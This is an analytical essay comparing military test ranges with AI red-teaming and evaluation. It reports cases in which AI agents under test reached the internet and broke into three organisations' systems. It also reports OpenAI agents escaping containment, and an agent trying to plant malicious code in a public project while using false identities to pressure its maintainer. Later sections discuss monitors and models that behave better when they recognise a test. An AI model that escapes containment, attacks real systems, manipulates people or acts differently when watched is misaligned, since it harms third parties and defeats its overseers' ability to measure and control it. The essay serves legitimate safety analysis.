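Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad*. A mistake in an outside tester's set-up had given the models internet access, and they got into the systems of three organisations. UK AISI reported a separate case in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. It counted 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. In one run, an agent tried to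 put malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to influence the person in charge of it. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting damage.

The two sets of figures measure different things. Three incidents in Anthropic's 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while 10 runs in 122 is 8 per cent. But an unknown number of Anthropic's runs had no way to reach the internet, so the lower rate is weak evidence of how the models behave when they have access.

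| On a weapons range | In a test of a model | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A cleared danger area | Computers isolated from the internet | A mistake left one set-up open; OpenAI's agents found their own way out of another |
| Tracking that doesn't rely on the weapon | Live monitoring of the agent's actions | OpenAI noticed six days after the intrusion ended |
| A command that ends the flight | An automatic block that ends the task | Anthropic added one afterwards |

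### What the developers changed

Anthropic now uses a classifier to watch for models that probe the limits of a test or unexpectedly reach the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. This is close to an automatic version of the stop command on a military test range. The company also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and has unreleased models try to break out so it can fix the weaknesses they find.

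Outside testers have to accept new rules as well. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists isolated environments without internet access, continuous monitoring and a check on whether the assigned task is possible, since a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another. Testers must also state which actions they allow, similar to the rules of engagement that Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt from cybersecurity.

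OpenAI promised tighter network restrictions, stronger isolation and better monitoring, including of its models' reasoning. Its report says that security controls must be independent of one another, a principle that test ranges also follow. It also says that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident. If so, OpenAI could have monitored the test without limiting what the model tried, just as radar tracks a missile without affecting its flight.

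Range safety has the clearest case for adoption of any military practice, but it doesn't transfer completely. A missile runs out of fuel and doesn't look for a way out of the range. OpenAI's agents did look for a way out, so containment that holds today's model may not hold the next one. Stopping an agent also doesn't delete data it has already copied or code it has left on someone else's computer. Military ranges can usually keep the public out, but UK AISI wanted to see how models behaved on the real internet. It responded by adding stricter network controls, live monitoring and more review of test designs.

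### Automated search for military failures

In the other direction, the most obvious lesson the military can take from AI developers is to use programs to search for failures. In *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) wants the armed forces to test AI against thousands of ambiguous situations, such as a convoy of the kind of pickup trucks that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. He also proposes specialised red teams to try to trick AI into violating the law of armed conflict.

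Callahan works for Scale AI, which develops AI evaluations, and he gives no results from running an automated search on a weapon. His best evidence comes from a set of foreign-policy scenarios that Scale AI built with a Washington research institute. Language models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. This shows a large set of scenarios can reveal a bias, but experts wrote the scenarios, so it doesn't show what an automated search would add.

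A case invented by Kwik shows what it might add. A drone mistakes civilians for targets when it sees a traditional clothing pattern from one particular angle. Suppose there are 200 patterns, 72 directions and 10 heights, which makes 144,000 combinations, and only one of them causes the failure. If testers fly 500 different combinations chosen at random, the chance that they include the dangerous one is

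500/144,000 ≈ 0.35 per cent.

A simulator that checks ten combinations a second would cover all of them in four hours. It would find the failure only if it reproduced how the cloth looks through the drone's camera and the testers had thought to vary the clothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely heavily on automation because Microsoft has too many products to test by hand, but they still regard human judgement as crucial.

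### Publishing and retesting defences

Because developers had published the twelve language-model defences, outsiders could show that most of them were weak. An armed force can't publish a missile's guidance system, but it could give a frozen copy to a second team with security clearances, let that team design its own attacks and reward it for overturning the first result. The main drawback would be the time this takes from scarce experts.

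A closed community can also share reports of failures. In Kwik's example, several platoons fly the same drone and report similar incidents. He recommends that forces collect and analyse such reports, then warn other units and adjust how they use the system. The next user then doesn't have to rediscover the fault, which is one of the main benefits of publication.

The AI field is less open than its research papers suggest. Ren and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives not to disclose red-teaming results, because the results could damage their reputation. Sinha and colleagues give a better reason for delay, which is that some weaknesses in AI have no known fix, so publishing one may help attackers for years. They recommend longer waiting periods and more coordination before disclosure. For weapons, the waiting period might last as long as the weapon is in service.

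Armed forces could still publish how demanding their tests were, as the Air Force could for the X-62A's dogfights without giving away who won.

### The Pentagon's medical crowd

The Pentagon has already borrowed the practice of crowdsourced red-teaming. In the autumn of 2024, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran a red-teaming exercise on medical uses of language models with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit. An earlier exercise that spring offered a cash bounty, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, a copy of the official announcement.

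More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) reports that the participants were volunteers who wrote requests based on realistic situations and used fictional cases to protect patients' privacy. The organisers hid the models' identities to prevent bias.

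The participants produced more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases. A spokesperson said some of the biases related to demographics and could affect military healthcare, but gave few other details. The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) quotes a senior health official who expected the findings to be crucial to the department's policies on medical AI.

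The 200 participants produced 800 findings, but that figure is hard to interpret. The Pentagon didn't say how many conversations they held, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. It also didn't say how many findings were serious, how many were duplicates or how they were divided among the three models. Hiding the models' names was sensible during the exercise, but because the names stayed hidden afterwards, a hospital can't use the results to choose between them.

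A civilian exercise was more open. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes an event that put at least one clinician and one computer scientist at each table. The clinicians contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, and the technical participants knew how to push the model towards its limits. The paper presents a dataset of the adversarial requests with the participants' notes, which other researchers can use.

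The military participants were instructed to simulate ordinary medical work, so they were closer to typical users than to attackers. This is a good way to find errors and bias but a poor way to learn what a hostile intelligence service could do. The Pentagon's exercise is therefore evidence that the armed forces can organise a crowd to test an unclassified use, but not that a crowd would help test a weapon.

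The office planned to turn the findings into benchmarks for judging future vendors, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar programmes. It would need to withhold some cases from the vendors, as the Pentagon's manual on AI-enabled systems requires. In a keynote the following year, Johnson (2025) listed red-teaming of frontier AI among the office's activities, though that mention does not show how much testing took place.

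### Whether AI red-teaming deserves its name

Critics doubt that the AI industry adopted the substance of red-teaming along with the name. Feffer and colleagues raised the charge of "security theater", visible precautions that reassure people without making them safer. According to Ren and colleagues' summary of their argument, red-teaming lacks clear guidelines and reporting standards. Organisations should define its goals, choose realistic threat models and decide beforehand how they will report and fix the problems they find.

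Majumdar and colleagues see red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should start before anyone builds anything. They think the industry has lost this more basic practice, and that companies that test only a finished model miss its purpose. After the September 2001 attacks, the American military set up training at Fort Leavenworth to teach officers to challenge assumptions and consider other points of view. An AI red team in that tradition would first ask whether a problem needs AI and what the system must never do. It would then continue through seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement.

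Sinha and colleagues also find AI red-teaming too narrow, but their remedy is to make it a branch of cyber red-teaming, with realistic imitation of attackers and formal rules for each engagement. Majumdar and colleagues also admire the discipline of cybersecurity, but complain that it turned red-teaming into a purely adversarial exercise. Part of the dispute is therefore whether to recover the military tradition of playing the enemy or that of questioning the plan. Feffer is also one of Sinha's co-authors, so these criticisms aren't entirely independent.

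Other people argue that AI differs too much from ordinary software for cybersecurity's methods to fit. They want separate bounty programmes and reporting centres for AI flaws, and fear that adopting cybersecurity's existing structure would hold back a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the AI or the software around it. The OpenAI incident supports their point, because the agents escaped through ordinary software.

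Microsoft's account is the best defence of current practice. By October 2024 its team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The team attacked complete systems, considered ordinary users and refused to count a score on a fixed set of questions as red-teaming. The charge that red-teaming is theatre doesn't fit that description. But the account is Microsoft's own and contains only lessons and selected cases. It doesn't report what share of findings the product teams fixed or how often a finding delayed a launch.

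A company could help show that its red-teaming is a real test by stating beforehand which results would postpone a release, then publishing whether any of them occurred. Majumdar and colleagues say that red-teaming becomes merely performative if nobody tracks the problems it finds, fixes them and checks the fixes. Practice varies. Anthropic rebuilt its constitutional classifiers after several red teams had attacked them, whereas most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had never faced a serious attacker.

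### What a trial costs and who can see it

The price of a trial limits what either field can learn. Suppose each trial costs c and the budget is B, which pays for B/c trials. If none of them fails, the rule of three puts the highest credible failure rate at

3/(B/c) = 3c/B.

A budget of $10 million buys a military tester 200 flights at $50,000 each, or an AI developer a billion queries at one cent each. If the tests find no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1.5 per cent for the flights and three in a billion for the queries. The limit for the queries, however, applies only to attackers like those in the test.

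Secrecy also affects military testing and AI red-teaming differently. An army tries to hide its system from the enemy, and the enemy hides his preparations from the army. A chatbot's provider has to let strangers use its product, but unless it has released the model's parameters, it may get a warning that few armies get, because it can look in its records for an attack taking shape over thousands of attempts.

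### Repairs and physical limits

Developers can update an AI model for all its users at once, but this makes it quicker to repair than a weapon only if somebody has found a remedy. Conventional software flaws often need only a small change in the code, whereas Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied adversarial images for more than a decade with little progress towards robust classifiers.

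Some weaknesses in conventional computing can't be fully removed, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. The industry blocks known versions, makes attacks harder and adds other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating AI weaknesses in the same way. Armed forces can also limit what a system is used for. If a drone can't recognise tanks under netting, a commander can stop using it for that task the same afternoon, long before an engineer has a solution.

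Physical limits help military testers narrow the range of opponents they consider. A jammer needs power and must be within range, and a pattern meant to fool a distant aircraft may have to be as big as a football field. A text attack has no physical size, can be copied almost for free and works at any distance, so AI testers can rule out very few attacks as impossible.

The nearest equivalent is a limit on the model's ability. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft observe that a small model may not understand a request written in code, in which case an attack that hides instructions that way can't work. But this protection disappears as models improve. They found that larger models in one family generally followed instructions better, which made them more useful and may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

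### Models that recognise a test

A language model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial company name or a task that is too neat, and behave differently. Suppose a model does something harmful in a share h of ordinary cases, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured rate is

(1 − r)h.

If the true rate h is 2 per cent and the model recognises r = 90 per cent of tests, testers will measure 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. If the model recognises every test, they will measure zero, however many trials they run. The rule of three doesn't give a valid upper bound here, because the trials no longer represent real use.

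An AI model under test may change its behaviour if it can tell that it is being tested. The pilot who plays the enemy on a military range is a poor analogue. He knows that the fight is a test, but the testers are measuring the aircraft he is fighting, so it doesn't matter to them whether he would behave differently in a war. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison because their software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. However, Volkswagen's engineers designed that deception, while a model could learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

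Sinha and colleagues compare a model that pursues its own aims with an insider threat, such as an employee who betrays an organisation. Because such a person can prepare for an interview, security services also limit his access and watch what he does at work. Developers can similarly restrict a model's permissions and monitor it after release, although some harm may occur before anyone notices.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its incidents partly to "motivated reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to suit a conclusion it has already reached. The company was still investigating how far the models understood that they were attacking real systems. A model that wrongly believes it is in an exercise may do things it would otherwise refuse. Teaching models to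 recognise tests more accurately would therefore reduce this danger but increase the other.

This makes containment harder to combine with realism. Obvious barriers protect outsiders but make it easier for a model to recognise the test. A test that looks exactly like ordinary work gives better evidence, but if it uses real accounts and a real internet connection, a failure will harm real people. Weapons testers can add as many barriers as they like, because barriers don't change how a missile flies.
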